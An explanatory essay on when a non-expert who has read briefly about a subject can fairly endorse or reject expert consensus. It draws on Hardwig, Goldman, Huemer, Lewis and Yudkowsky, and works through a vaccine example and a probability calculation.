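# When a non-expert who has researched a topic briefly can fairly reject or endorse expert consensus

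## The question and the terms it needs

Most of what anyone believes about medicine, physics or the economy comes from other people. Philosophers who work in social epistemology, the study of how people get knowledge from one another, ask how far someone without training in a subject should trust those who have it. Now that journals and databases are easy to search, one version of this question has become common, which is whether someone who has read about a subject for an evening or a week can fairly say that the specialists are right or wrong.

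Suppose specialists overwhelmingly agree that a certain vaccine does not cause a certain nerve disorder, but a rumour that it does has spread. An accountant with no medical training spends three hours one evening reading about it. She reads some abstracts, a news report, a long and very confident blog post against the specialists, and a thread in which people argue about the post. Then she comments under the news report, saying whether she thinks the specialists are right.

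Her three hours count as brief research, which is minutes to days of reading or searching without training in the field. She is a non-expert (a novice) about vaccines, whatever she knows about tax. She is judging an expert consensus, meaning agreement among the great majority of experts in the relevant field on a particular claim. The same specialists may disagree about how often to give the vaccine, which their consensus does not cover.

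### Four verdicts

The commenter can endorse the consensus by deference, accepting the specialists' word that the vaccine does not cause the disorder without claiming to have checked. She can endorse it on the merits, claiming that she has weighed the studies herself and that the specialists have read them correctly. She can also suspend judgement, or reject the consensus and say that the vaccine causes the disorder.

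Endorsement on the merits has a good deal in common with rejection on the merits, even though readers will probably sort her comment only by the side it takes. Both require an ability to assess the evidence. If three hours of reading can't equip her to show that the specialists misread the studies, it can't equip her to show that they read them well either. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gives the example of a patient who suspects that his doctor is incompetent. The patient would generally have to know what doctors know before he could confirm or dispel the suspicion. Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, concludes that laypeople who go into the evidence on a specialist question should expect to be unable to confirm the expert view or disconfirm its rivals.

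The two commenters are still in different positions. If the endorser is wrong to think she has verified the consensus, she can drop that claim and keep her belief, because the specialists' word supports it. The commenter who wrongly thinks she has refuted the consensus has no such support for her belief. But the endorser's confidence depends on her own reading of the studies, so she may lose it when she reads a blog post with an objection she cannot answer.

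A layperson may also reject a consensus because they distrust the specialists, without disputing the studies. Hardwig allows that a layperson may rationally refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. But this exception supports less than people usually draw from it. Evidence that the specialists took money from the manufacturer removes a reason to believe that the vaccine is harmless, but gives little reason to believe that it causes a nerve disorder. With only that evidence, the commenter should suspend judgement.

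Hardwig thinks the rational course for a layperson is to suspend judgement when experts are divided, because casual inquiry cannot settle what sustained inquiry has left open. When experts agree, suspending judgement means not taking their word, and the commenter needs a reason for that, as she would for outright rejection, though a weaker reason might do. Even if she suspends judgement, she may have to decide next week whether to take the vaccine.

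### What "fairly" can mean

A verdict can be fair because it is likely to be true, because the person who holds it has good reason to trust it, or because that person honestly states what it is based on. Verdicts are fair in one of these senses but not another more often than one might expect.

Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), in *Do Your Own Research*, distinguish how likely an inquiry is to reach the truth from whether the inquirer has good reason to trust it. Suppose you check whether it is raining by looking for drops on the window, unaware that a neighbour's faulty sprinkler wets the glass for an hour or more twice a day. You have done nothing foolish, but your method will often mislead you. If you know about the sprinkler and still rely on the window, you are at fault, even on a day when it is raining. From such cases they derive two conditions that any competent inquiry must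 meet. The inquirer's ways of acquiring and evaluating evidence must lead to an accurate answer often enough, and the inquirer must not be in a position to recognise that the inquiry is irresponsible. The first condition allows for occasional error, so looking at the window would be perfectly good research if the sprinkler ran for only ten seconds a week, at 3:45 in the morning.

A commenter who pronounces on vaccine trials while knowing that she cannot tell a sound trial from a poor one judges unfairly, even if she is right about the vaccine. She is in the same position as someone who knows about the sprinkler. Someone who defers to experts can also judge fairly and be wrong. Hardwig grants that a person can have good reasons for a false belief taken from experts, either because a careful check failed to expose a fraud or because the best experts of the day are mistaken.

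Fairness also requires honesty about the basis for one's view. "I went through the research and the specialists are right" is unfair if the writer read four abstracts and believes the conclusion because the specialists do. The belief may well be true and well supported, but the writer misreports the support, and a reader may count the comment as an extra opinion in favour when it only repeats the specialists'. People who reject the consensus, when asked for their evidence, often reply that they have done extensive research and that the questioner should do the same. Ballantyne and colleagues class this reply as a red herring because, even if everyone accepts that the research took place, that fact does not answer a request for evidence.

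### Who counts as an expert

Most later discussion starts from the definition of an expert in Goldman's *Experts* (2001). It covers people with superior knowledge of a subject, not those who excel at a practical skill, such as violinists and billiards players. An expert in this sense has more true beliefs about the subject than the vast majority of people, fewer false ones, or both. If nearly everyone is full of errors about a subject, someone who avoids a few of them is still no expert, so Goldman adds the admittedly vague requirement that an expert possess a substantial body of truths. The expert must also have the skill to use this knowledge to reach true answers to new questions.

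Goldman then divides the questions in a field into primary and secondary. Primary questions are the ones the field exists to answer, such as whether the vaccine causes the disorder. Secondary questions concern the state of the debate, such as what studies exist and what prominent researchers make of them. An expert in the strong sense has unusually extensive knowledge of both. Goldman concedes that there may also be a weak sense, which covers someone with extensive knowledge of only the secondary questions. A researcher who has read every vaccine study but is largely wrong about vaccines could be an expert only in this weak sense. Three hours of research can give the commenter a little knowledge, mostly of the secondary questions. She may learn, for example, that most of the studies found no link.

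Goldman also distinguishes experts from reputed experts, whom people widely believe to be experts, whether or not the belief is correct. If the definition of an expert requires true beliefs, a whole field that was deeply mistaken about its subject would contain no strong experts, only reputed ones. A genuine expert can still be wrong on a given point, since someone can have far more true beliefs than most people but also some false ones. So a commenter who says "these people are not really experts" is making a much larger claim than one who says "the experts are wrong about this."

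Hardwig ties the word "expert" less closely to truth. He points out that if only people with correct views counted as experts, even the experts themselves often couldn't tell who was one. He defines an expert as someone who has carried out prolonged, systematic inquiry and whose views are therefore less likely to be mistaken than a layperson's. Outsiders can more easily check whether someone has done such inquiry, but this helps only in subjects where long inquiry brings people closer to the truth.

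Grundmann raises sharper objections in *Experts*, a later essay with the same short title as Goldman's. If having fewer false beliefs were enough to make someone an expert, a person who suspended judgement on nearly everything would qualify. If an expert needed both more true beliefs and fewer false ones, real experts might not qualify, because they form so many beliefs about their subject that they make more errors than people who never think about it. Grundmann also describes Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend, who answers any question immediately and almost always correctly. Max can produce true mathematical beliefs on demand, but nobody would call him a mathematician. Goldman's requirement of skill may not exclude him, since it allows an expert to consult outside sources. Grundmann's own definition excludes him because it requires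 a person to have more of the relevant evidence than most people, reason from it better, and be good enough at the subject as a result.

The case of Max shows that Goldman's account must also require the skill in answering new questions to be the person's own. With that addition, the account works well enough for the vaccine dispute. It also explains why reading reliable material does not make the commenter an expert, however much she remembers. Expertise is also narrow. Levy notes that an expert in cognitive neuroscience will often be unable to assess a developmental neuroscientist's claims, so many people with doctorates would read the vaccine studies as novices.

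### Judging the claim and judging the people

First-order assessment means judging a claim by the evidence and arguments for it. The commenter attempts this when she opens a trial report and asks whether the comparison group was suitable. Second-order assessment means judging a claim by the reliability of the people who make it, based on their training, how many of them agree, and what they stand to gain. Deference means believing a claim because experts hold it, rather than because one has assessed the evidence, so it needs only second-order assessment.

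Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, bases a case for democracy on this distinction. Anderson argues that although ordinary citizens cannot directly assess the complex science behind public policy, they can reliably assess whether trustworthy scientists have reached a consensus. Anderson tests this on human-caused global warming and concludes that the assessment is easy for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web. Global warming is a well-documented subject, however, and the assessment may be harder on others.

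In practice the two kinds of assessment overlap, because a reader can use the same page for both. Goldman imagines a novice watching two specialists debate. One answers every objection, while the other leaves some unanswered. The novice cannot tell whether the answers are correct, so the arguments give her no direct justification for either conclusion. She can still take the performance as a sign that one debater knows more, which gives her what Goldman calls indirect justification. Debate performance is one of five kinds of evidence that Goldman thinks a novice might use. Grundmann doubts that it carries any substantial weight, since a quack may perform as well as a genuine expert.

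Levy calls reading "shallow research" when it aims at second-order assessment, that is, finding out whom to believe, and relies on sources that are addressed to non-experts and that the reader has good reason to think reliable. The commenter could have spent her evening this way, reading an encyclopedia article and a health agency's summary, and ended by deferring to the experts. Three hours is a reasonable amount of time for that task but a very short time for evaluating the epidemiology of a nerve disorder.

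Philosophers disagree about how complete deference has to be. Grundmann holds that treating someone as an authority means adopting their judgement regardless of one's other reasons for or against the claim. As he notes, Jennifer Lackey disagrees and regards experts as advisers whose word is weighty evidence. Suppose the commenter has a friend who fell ill soon after the injection. Grundmann's view implies that the commenter should give the illness no weight once she knows what the specialists think, while on Lackey's view she could still give it some.

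### From the *Charmides* to "do your own research"

The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), in which Socrates and Critias discuss whether temperance could be a "science of science", a knowledge of what oneself and others know and do not know. Socrates asks whether someone with only this knowledge could tell a true doctor from an impostor. He argues that testing the doctor requires looking at cases of health and disease and asking whether what the doctor says is true and what he does is right. Only someone with medical knowledge could do that, so the examiner "would have to be a doctor, in addition to his temperance". Critias concedes this rather quickly, but a patient can at least notice whether he got better, though he may not know whether the doctor was responsible.

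Hardwig stated the modern version in 1985: a layperson can have good reasons to believe something by having good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. He held that patients should leave a diagnosis to their doctors even when the doctors contradict one another and the patient has done a little reading beforehand.

The opposite advice now circulates as a slogan, "do your own research". Its origin is uncertain. Researchers on conspiracy movements told Ballantyne and colleagues that it probably arose with social media, but the earliest source Ballantyne and colleagues know of is Milton William Cooper, an American broadcaster and conspiracy theorist whose book appeared in 1991. Cooper told his audience to "read everything, believe nothing until you can prove it with your own research". Immanuel Velikovsky, another fringe figure, claimed from 1950 onwards that other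 planets had nearly collided with the Earth in ancient times. Unlike Cooper, he discouraged his followers from investigating for themselves and expected them to defer to him.

Ballantyne and colleagues also suggest, while acknowledging that they are speculating, that the idea has more respectable origins. Descartes resolved to accept only what he could clearly see to be true, the Royal Society of London adopted the motto "take nobody's word for it", and Kant urged people to dare to think for themselves. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that the idea descends from these sources.

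Barncard (2023), in *During pandemic, proponents of ‘doing your own research’ believed more COVID misinformation*, reports that the phrase "do your own research" was already common in online anti-vaccine rhetoric when the communication researcher Sedona Chinn began studying it in 2019. It spread much further in 2020 through the pandemic and QAnon, an American conspiracy movement. According to Your Local Epidemiologist's *How should we respond to people “doing their own research?”*, some people now take the phrase as a call to think critically before making a health decision, while others, especially in science and medicine, think it expresses the mistaken belief that a Google or chatbot search can replace years of training.

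Part of the trouble is that the slogan has several uses. Ballantyne and colleagues describe it as a command, a signal that the speaker values independence, and a move in debate that shifts the burden of proof or ends the exchange. Mainly, though, they take it to mean a method of answering the question yourself, without depending on other people's answers. A commenter using this method would make a first-order assessment of the vaccine studies. Chinn has spent years studying the slogan's connection with misinformation, but calls it generally excellent advice and cites research in which people who look for more information about their own health conditions have better treatment outcomes. Patients can do that kind of reading without judging the specialists.

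## Arguments for accepting what experts agree on

Patients who read about their own conditions still take most of what they read on trust, because they did not run the trials and few of them could judge whether the trials were run well. Since this position is common, advocates of deference argue that for most people, on most specialist questions, trusting the experts works better than the alternatives.

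### Believing without the evidence

Hardwig starts by listing things he believes but has no evidence for, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He also suspects that no amount of study would give him the evidence for relativity, because he struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus.

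Hardwig thinks a layperson can rationally take an expert's word even if she has not done the inquiry behind a belief, could not do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. His main argument is that people in a complex culture collectively know far more that bears on their beliefs than any one of them could learn. If rational belief required having the evidence yourself, most beliefs in such a culture would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the culture learned more. So deference must sometimes be rational, though this doesn't settle which experts to believe.

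Hardwig denies that a layperson's reasons for trusting experts are evidence for what she believes. In his view, the case for a vaccine's safety is no stronger after she learns that specialists have studied it, and a chain of people trusting one another has to end with someone who has the studies. People who think in terms of probability may object that specialists are more likely to call a vaccine safe if it is safe, so their word is evidence even for someone who hasn't seen the studies. Hardwig expects this objection and replies that most of his argument survives it as long as the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's, which they do.

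Experts depend on one another, just as laypeople depend on experts. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, from a series of experiments that cost perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the 99 would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know such a result without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. Unlike laypeople, physicists can guard against a colleague's bias by testing the colleague's arguments. A layperson can check an expert only by asking other experts, whom the layperson must also trust.

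### Huemer's three strategies

Hardwig's argument allows a capable layperson to think a question through instead of deferring to experts. Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, argues that this is usually a mistake. He imagines an ordinary person interested in a public controversy on which many experts have published. She most wants a true belief, but would rather have no belief than a false one. She is not exceptionally intelligent and has no important evidence that the experts lack.

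Huemer compares three strategies a non-expert could follow. Under Credulity, she finds out what most experts think, ideally from a poll, and believes it. Under Skepticism, she suspends judgement at once. Under Critical Thinking, she gathers arguments and evidence from all sides, assesses them herself, and believes what they seem to her to support, or suspends judgement if she forms no clear impression. This version of critical thinking is purer than what most people practise, because it gives no weight to the fact that an expert holds a view, even when the expert's reasons seem good.

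Huemer points out that nobody would tell a friend with chronic abdominal pain to make up their own mind about it, though philosophy textbooks routinely give students this advice. He asks us to imagine two devices that detect whether an object has some property, one accurate 80% of the time and the other 60%. If you could use only one, you would choose the more accurate one. You might still form no belief because 80% seemed too low to justify one, but that would be no reason to prefer the other device. Huemer thinks this holds even if the less accurate device is your own eyesight.

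Suppose the experts agree, as they do about the vaccine, and the commenter tries Critical Thinking anyway. If she ends up agreeing with them, she could have reached the same belief sooner through Credulity. If she disagrees, the mistake is probably hers, because any single expert is no more likely to be mistaken than she is, and the whole community is less likely still. If she ends up undecided, she has probably missed a true belief, unless she demands much stronger evidence than the experts do.

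Huemer doesn't give enough support for the step from the single expert to the community. Many experts are more reliable than one only if they reached their view somewhat independently. If a thousand epidemiologists all rely on one faulty registry, their agreement is little more reliable than the opinion of one of them. But the argument doesn't need this step, because if even a single expert is more reliable than the commenter, Credulity is a better strategy for her than using her own judgement.

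Huemer and Hardwig both recommend suspending judgement when experts disagree. This makes sense when experts split evenly on a yes-or-no question, because half of them are wrong and, on average, they have done no better than a coin flip. Between an even split and near-unanimity, the more a person minds being wrong, the stronger the consensus they should require before believing it.

In Huemer's other argument, a student who has passed a critical thinking course tells his professor that he has studied ethics thoroughly and now accepts non-cognitivism, roughly the view that moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Few professors would adopt the view on his word. But if his method is too unreliable to convince the professor, it's hard to see why it should convince the student. He might object that he has seen the arguments, while the professor has heard only his conclusion.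 But the professor already knows that he studied the arguments and found them convincing, and that other people have used the same method and reached conflicting conclusions. The commenter can apply the same test by asking how much a stranger's three hours of reading about vaccines would change her mind.

### Using both methods

Huemer argues against the compromise of giving some weight to the experts and some to one's own assessment of the evidence. He says that an amateur's impression deserves less weight than a typical expert's, so it will hardly matter once she has counted all the experts, and that people tend to overrate their own impressions. More information generally helps an ideal reasoner, but a real person who adds her own impression to the experts' may well give it too much weight and end up less accurate.

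The example of the two devices shows how much of this is right. Suppose you can use both, their errors are independent, and the property is as likely to be present as absent. When the devices agree, their shared answer is right about 86% of the time. When they disagree, the better device is right about 73% of the time. The worse device's result should therefore affect how confident you are, but never which answer you accept. Whether reading the evidence does harm is a separate question that depends on how badly people overrate themselves.

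Huemer also considers whether his argument defeats itself. Most professors of philosophy recommend critical thinking, so an ordinary reader who follows Credulity would seem to have to reject his conclusion. He answers that he is writing for professors of philosophy, and that enough of them must assess his argument on its merits before they can settle the matter by polling one another. This answer is consistent, but a layperson who follows his advice has no reason to believe his conclusion until he persuades those professors.

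### Which premises the critics damage

Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, argues that reasonable credulity already involves critical thinking. If it is responsible to trust the right authorities, it must also be responsible to do the thinking this requires. Vaidya (2013), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, agrees that Credulity is unworkable without critical thinking. Unless someone has polled the experts, the layperson must work out who they are and what most of them think. This weakens the premise that Credulity and Critical Thinking are separate options. It weakens Huemer's advice much less, because identifying the experts and their majority view doesn't involve judging the studies.

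*Critical thinking and epistemic responsibility* (2013), a conference paper, rejects Huemer's definition, arguing that critical thinkers accept some reliance on authority. It also calls his notion of responsibility impoverished and too individualistic. The objection to the definition is fair, and it limits what Huemer has shown about critical thinking as teachers understand it. But the commenter who claims to have checked the studies herself is attempting something close to what Huemer describes.

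Vaidya's deeper objection is to the premise that thinking for yourself is responsible only if it is the most reliable method available. A person may accept a less reliable method for the sake of practice. A novice may occasionally find a counterexample that the specialists missed, and if everyone deferred, a field would eventually run out of people able to justify its views. Vaidya also thinks that a democracy needs citizens who agree to policies because they understand the reasons for them. These are good reasons to read the studies, but they don't make the reader's verdict more likely to be true. Huemer gives a similar answer to the objection that universities must train future philosophers, arguing that a later benefit to knowledge doesn't make the student's present belief more rational.

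Vaidya raises a stronger objection to the comparison with medicine. A dispute about gun control is partly about facts, such as rates of accidental death, and partly about how to weigh liberty against safety, and it isn't clear that anyone is an expert on the second part. Vaidya cites experiments by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which even philosophers with doctorates in ethics judged moral cases differently depending on the order in which they saw them. If there are no experts on values, Huemer's argument doesn't apply to such questions. If there are, they disagree, and his advice would be to suspend judgement on nearly every question of value, which is hard to live by. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how hard it is to tell what a correct solution would look like, Vaidya gives medicine a 2, investment a 4 and morality an 8. These are rough guesses, but medicine's low score means the objection hardly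 affects the vaccine case. Vaidya accepts that on some questions, thinking for yourself is not the responsible choice.

In *me vs huemer*, the economist David Friedman accepts climatologists' forecasts of temperature but sees no reason to accept their conclusions about what warming will cost, because those depend on economics, which is his field and not theirs. In reply, Huemer agreed that climate scientists are not experts on the human effects of climate change. He also agreed that someone as able as Friedman should think such issues through, but said that very few people are that able. Their agreement suggests that a layperson should first check what the consensus covers.

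Friedman also warns that if most people believed whatever the experts agreed on, partisans would try to use funding, promotions and journals to control who counted as an expert. That could make a consensus less reliable over time. But if most people did their own research, partisans would have as much reason to influence what amateurs read, and would probably find it easier.

### One's own impression and one's considered belief

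Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* presents the strongest version of the case. Lewis argues that your own conviction about a claim should count for no more than that of one other person who is equally reliable on the subject. On specialist questions, where many people are more reliable than you, it should count for almost nothing. On this view, your belief should match an idealised consensus of experts.

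Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After a full discussion, Adam gives a probability of 0.8 that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice gives 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about the tree, but he knows they are equally reliable, so he has no reason to favour either and should say 0.6. Over thousands of such disagreements, he would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by leaning towards one of them. Adam knows everything that Oliver knows, so Lewis thinks he should move to 0.6 as well. Adam has also looked at the leaves, but his 0.8 already reflects that, so giving his own estimate extra weight because of it would count the leaves twice.

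Simple averaging can give the wrong answer when people have different evidence, as Lewis acknowledges with a puzzle from Hal Finney. Two coins have both landed heads, and two people have each seen one of them. Each gives a probability of one half that both are heads. The average is one half, but anyone who had seen a tail would have said zero, so once they share their answers, each can be certain that both coins are heads. An amateur rarely has this kind of separate evidence, because she has usually read only a small part of what the specialists have read.

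The case for modesty gets stronger as the number of experts grows. If individual estimates scatter around the truth with independent errors, the average of ten has about a third of the typical error of one, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. Lewis compares an amateur to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds effectively nothing. Few expert consensuses are as reliable as an atomic clock, so the comparison exaggerates how little an amateur's judgment adds.

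Lewis's view lets people keep their own opinions. He distinguishes the probability a claim has "by my lights", on your own reading of the evidence, from the probability you give it all things considered, once you have allowed for what other people think. He says you should act on the second but usually report the first, so that others don't count the same opinion twice. Suppose that Charlie, another equal, gives the oak 0.4, as Beatrice first did. The average of the three first impressions, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, is about 0.53. But if Beatrice has already moved to 0.6 because of Adam's opinion and reports that number, Charlie will average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and get 0.6. The commenter could honestly, and perhaps usefully, write that one study looks worrying to her but that she thinks the specialists are probably right.

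The distinction also answers the complaint that modest people contribute nothing new. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who develops his own theories in macroeconomics but says that a dictator in his position should carry out the policy most economists favour. Lewis admits that some people may be unable to spend years on a theory they think is probably wrong.

He replies to several excuses for immodesty. A student who has taken one economics course may think that a simple argument refutes minimum wages, since employers will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than the minimum. But Lewis cites a poll in which 38 American economists split fairly evenly on whether a minimum wage would reduce employment among low-skilled workers. They all know the simple argument, so presumably they also know something that the student doesn't. (Friedman wrote as though academic economists shared his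 view that minimum wages reduce such employment, and Huemer took this as an appeal to a large majority. Even two well-read people can be wrong about what the consensus is.)

Lewis asks those who say that the experts are biased, "How are you better?" A bias that affects economists may affect amateurs just as much, and the economists still know more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has made the best-known case against modesty, thinks that people can sometimes predict where a whole profession will fail. Lewis suggests that people who think they have found new evidence predict how far experts would change their minds if they saw it, and then show it to them.

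Lewis acknowledges two difficulties with modesty. The first is that few epistemologists accept a modesty as strong as his, so by his own rule he should give it up. He responds by exempting modesty from itself, which he admits is inelegant, and notes that other theories of belief have similar problems. The second is choosing the experts. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was possible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said that it was. A layperson would have needed some understanding of the subject to recognise that the question belonged to physics. This difficulty weakens modesty most on new questions and those that fall between fields.

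### Reciting experts and questioning them

Amateurs often argue with each other online, each relying on different experts. Blanchard, in *Playing the Expert*, calls this "epistemic cosplay". He imagines two people without relevant training arguing about the origin of COVID-19. One finds the virologist Edward Holmes convincing and thinks the virus spread naturally from animals. The other prefers Robert Redfield, who thinks it leaked from a laboratory. Each memorises an expert's arguments and recites them to the other. Neither does what a scientist would call research, and in most cases neither could.

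Blanchard, a philosopher, recommends roughly Huemer's rule, which is to accept a consensus where there is one and otherwise suspend judgement. He argues that when experts disagree, an amateur who picks a side does no better than a coin toss unless she adds knowledge or skill that the experts on both sides lack. He thinks advocates of doing your own research never explain what that knowledge or skill is. He exempts patients who inform themselves, because they mostly contribute knowledge of their own histories and preferences, and arguments about whether to close schools in a pandemic, which depend partly on values.

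The comparison with a coin is too harsh. Someone who picks one expert because the other has a financial interest in the answer has used some evidence, even if she then only repeats her expert's arguments. But Blanchard is right that repeating those arguments adds nothing to them.

An objection can overturn a consensus only if it is both correct and new to the specialists. One that occurs to a novice after reading one or two popular accounts is unlikely to be both, even if it seems decisive. The novice can still ask whether the objection is sound and, if not, where it fails. Hardwig similarly holds that a layperson may raise criticisms, even devastating ones, but must leave it to people with the expert's training to judge them. Suppose a novice notices that one study followed patients for only six weeks. If she asks why six weeks is enough, she may learn that the disorder appears within a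 month. She is less likely to get an explanation if she announces that the specialists overlooked the problem, and she would probably be wrong.

A non-expert can ask an expert about her objection only if one is willing to answer. If she finds the answer unconvincing, Hardwig would say that she should accept that her objection fails, even though it still seems good to her. That is hard to do, but her failure to follow an explanation is weak evidence that the explanation is bad.

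### How much an amateur's verdict should change

These arguments all depend on how reliable amateurs and experts are, so it helps to put numbers on them. Let c be the probability that the consensus on a yes-or-no claim is right, and let r be the probability that the amateur's verdict on it is right. Assume that r is the same whether the consensus is right or wrong, which means that the amateur's errors are independent of the experts'. The values used here, c = 0.95 and r = 0.6, are only illustrations. With these values, an amateur who judged 1,000 consensus claims would on average get these results:

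| | Consensus right | Consensus wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur endorses | 570 | 20 | 590 |
| Amateur rejects | 380 | 30 | 410 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The consensus is right in 380 of the 410 cases that the non-expert rejects, so her rejection lowers confidence in it from 0.95 to about 0.93. It is right in 570 of the 590 cases that she endorses, so her endorsement raises confidence to about 0.97. In general, if c is the initial confidence in the consensus and r is the probability that she judges it correctly, the probability that the consensus is right is c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r] after a rejection and cr / [cr + (1 − c)(1 − r)] after an endorsement.

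Her verdicts therefore provide some information. When she agrees with the experts, their agreement can justify more confidence, so Huemer slightly understates its value. But she is right about only 600 of the claims, and would have been right about 950 if she had always deferred. Someone who knew both her verdict and the experts' would still do best to side with the experts on every claim.

If c is the reliability of the consensus and r is the reliability of the amateur, a rejection is more likely right than wrong only when (1 − c)r > c(1 − r). This simplifies to r > c, so the amateur has to be more reliable than the consensus.

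The same condition can be stated as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Before she gives her verdict, the odds that the consensus is right are c/(1 − c), or 19 to 1. She rejects 60% of wrong consensuses and 40% of right ones, so her rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the consensus being wrong. The ratio would have to be above 19 for the consensus to be more likely wrong than right, or above 99 if c were 0.99.

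This second version also covers people who spot one kind of case better than the other. Suppose someone detects 25 of the 50 wrong consensuses. Her rejections will be right more often than wrong only if she also rejects fewer than 25 of the 950 correct ones, or about 2.6%. She can meet this standard by almost always deferring, without knowing more than the experts in general. Most amateurs would fail it because they reject too many true claims.

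If eight amateurs like the commenter investigated separately and all rejected the consensus, their combined ratio would be 1.5 to the eighth power, or about 26, and the consensus would probably be wrong. But if all eight had read the same blog post, their agreement would count more like one amateur's judgment than eight. The experts don't need to be independent of one another for this calculation, because c is the reliability of their shared view, including any errors they have in common.

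Amateurs and experts may share errors too. Suppose that half the time the commenter repeats the specialists' conclusion from a summary, and otherwise judges as before. Her endorsement then raises confidence in the consensus only from 0.95 to about 0.956, while her rejection is as informative as before. Shared evidence can also weaken a rejection. If the consensus is wrong because the published studies are misleading, they may mislead her as well. She might then reject only 40% of wrong consensuses, the same share as of right ones, so her verdict would carry no information.

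Many amateurs start reading because they already suspect that the experts are wrong. Suppose such a person rejects 90% of wrong consensuses but also 80% of right ones. Their rejection lowers confidence that a consensus is right only from 0.95 to about 0.944. Their endorsement raises it from 0.95 to about 0.974, more than an unsuspicious amateur's endorsement would, because a suspicious reader seldom ends up agreeing with the experts.

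If an amateur's suspicion began with a retracted trial, c, the probability that the consensus is correct, may be lower for that claim than for consensus claims in general. At c = 0.8, the likelihood ratio needs to exceed only 4 for her rejection to make the consensus more likely wrong than right. If she judges such claims correctly 60% of the time (r = 0.6), the ratio is 1.5, and her rejection leaves the consensus with a probability of about 0.73. If the suspicion began with a rumour that spreads equally well whether or not it is true, c does not change.

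The calculation also assumes that the question has only two possible answers. If there are several, an amateur can correctly reject the experts' answer and still choose a wrong one.

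## Arguments for investigating, and how much study they require

Huemer allows two exceptions to his case for deferring to experts. A layperson may do better to assess the evidence herself if something about the experts makes them less able than ordinary people to reason carefully about the issue, or if most of them have never tried to. In either case, she needs good reason to believe that the exception applies.

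He is thinking mainly of bias. He cites the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who argues that people can use their intelligence to defend false beliefs they find pleasant, so an expert's intelligence may make a bias worse. But it isn't enough to say that experts may be biased, because laypeople may be biased too. Huemer gives the same reply to people who say that experts make careless mistakes. He also assumes that careful reasoning would settle the question fairly easily. If experts have neglected a hard question, a layperson who studies it for an evening probably won't settle it either.

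The commenter who read about the vaccine for three hours can't easily use either exception. The specialists have tried, since they have studied exactly her question. To use the other exception, she would have to show that bias makes them worse at reading the studies than she is. An outsider would have a better case if everyone in a field quoted a figure from one old paper that nobody had reread. If she read the paper and found that the figure wasn't in it, she would have shown, perhaps in an afternoon, that the experts hadn't tried.

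Levy thinks that amateurs who rely on their own judgment rarely do better than even an unreliable authority. An amateur who rejects the consensus is more likely to be right than wrong only if she is more reliable than the consensus, but whatever makes a subject hard for experts usually makes it hard for her too.

### Errors that nobody profits from correcting

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, proposes looking at what experts gain by being right. He starts with a joke about two economists who pass a $20 bill in the street. One says it can't be real, because somebody would have picked it up already. Yudkowsky thinks you should pick up a bill you see on a quiet street, but that one that seems to have lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or glued down.

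Thousands of highly paid people look for mistakes in the price of Microsoft shares. Anyone who finds one can make money by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price. An amateur who thinks he has found such a mistake should therefore doubt his own judgment first.

A central bank is in a different position. Only the Bank of Japan controls the supply of yen, and its governors earn no bonus when the economy grows. An outsider who sees that its policy is wrong can't profit from knowing this, because share prices already reflect what other investors know, and trading wouldn't change the policy anyway. A mistake can therefore last for years, even if it is costly and many people have noticed it. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be unsurprising to find the bank competent and only slightly surprising to find it incompetent.

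This argument is sensible, but it shows only that an error could survive. It lowers the confidence an outsider should have in the experts before she looks at the question, but she still needs evidence that they are wrong about it. It's also easy to pick out incentives that suit the conclusion one wants. A suspicious reader can say that vaccine researchers depend on manufacturers' money, while someone else can say that a researcher who proved that a common vaccine damages nerves would become famous. To know which incentive is stronger, the reader has to know a good deal about how the field works.

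### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky works on artificial intelligence and decision theory, and is not an economist. In a footnote to a report, he wrote that he would not use Japan to estimate how fast an advanced economy grows, because he thought its monetary policy was deranged (roughly, that the central bank was creating too little money). A friend he calls John asked how he could claim to know this. John pointed to other possible causes of Japan's slump, such as an ageing population, few women in paid work and heavy regulation. He had also seen Yudkowsky confidently contradict the mainstream before and turn out badly wrong, for instance when he endorsed the science writer Gary Taubes's theories about obesity.

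Yudkowsky took his criticism of the bank from economists' blogs. He decided that some of the writers, particularly Scott Sumner, knew better than the bank, because he had seen them make correct predictions before and their reasoning seemed sound as far as he could follow it. In a post at Econlib (2017), Sumner praised Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogue with a central banker, so Yudkowsky had presumably understood the main idea.

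He was therefore siding with some experts against others. A central bank's board is a small group of experts, and its policy isn't a consensus of economists. Ben Bernanke, who later ran the American central bank, and other well-regarded economists had written papers on what the Bank of Japan was doing wrong, and Japanese governments had pressed it to change course. A very modest person who surveyed economists might have reached the same verdict. Yudkowsky expects this reply and answers that if a central bank can go wrong despite all that criticism and pressure, outsiders shouldn't be surprised when other institutions do too.

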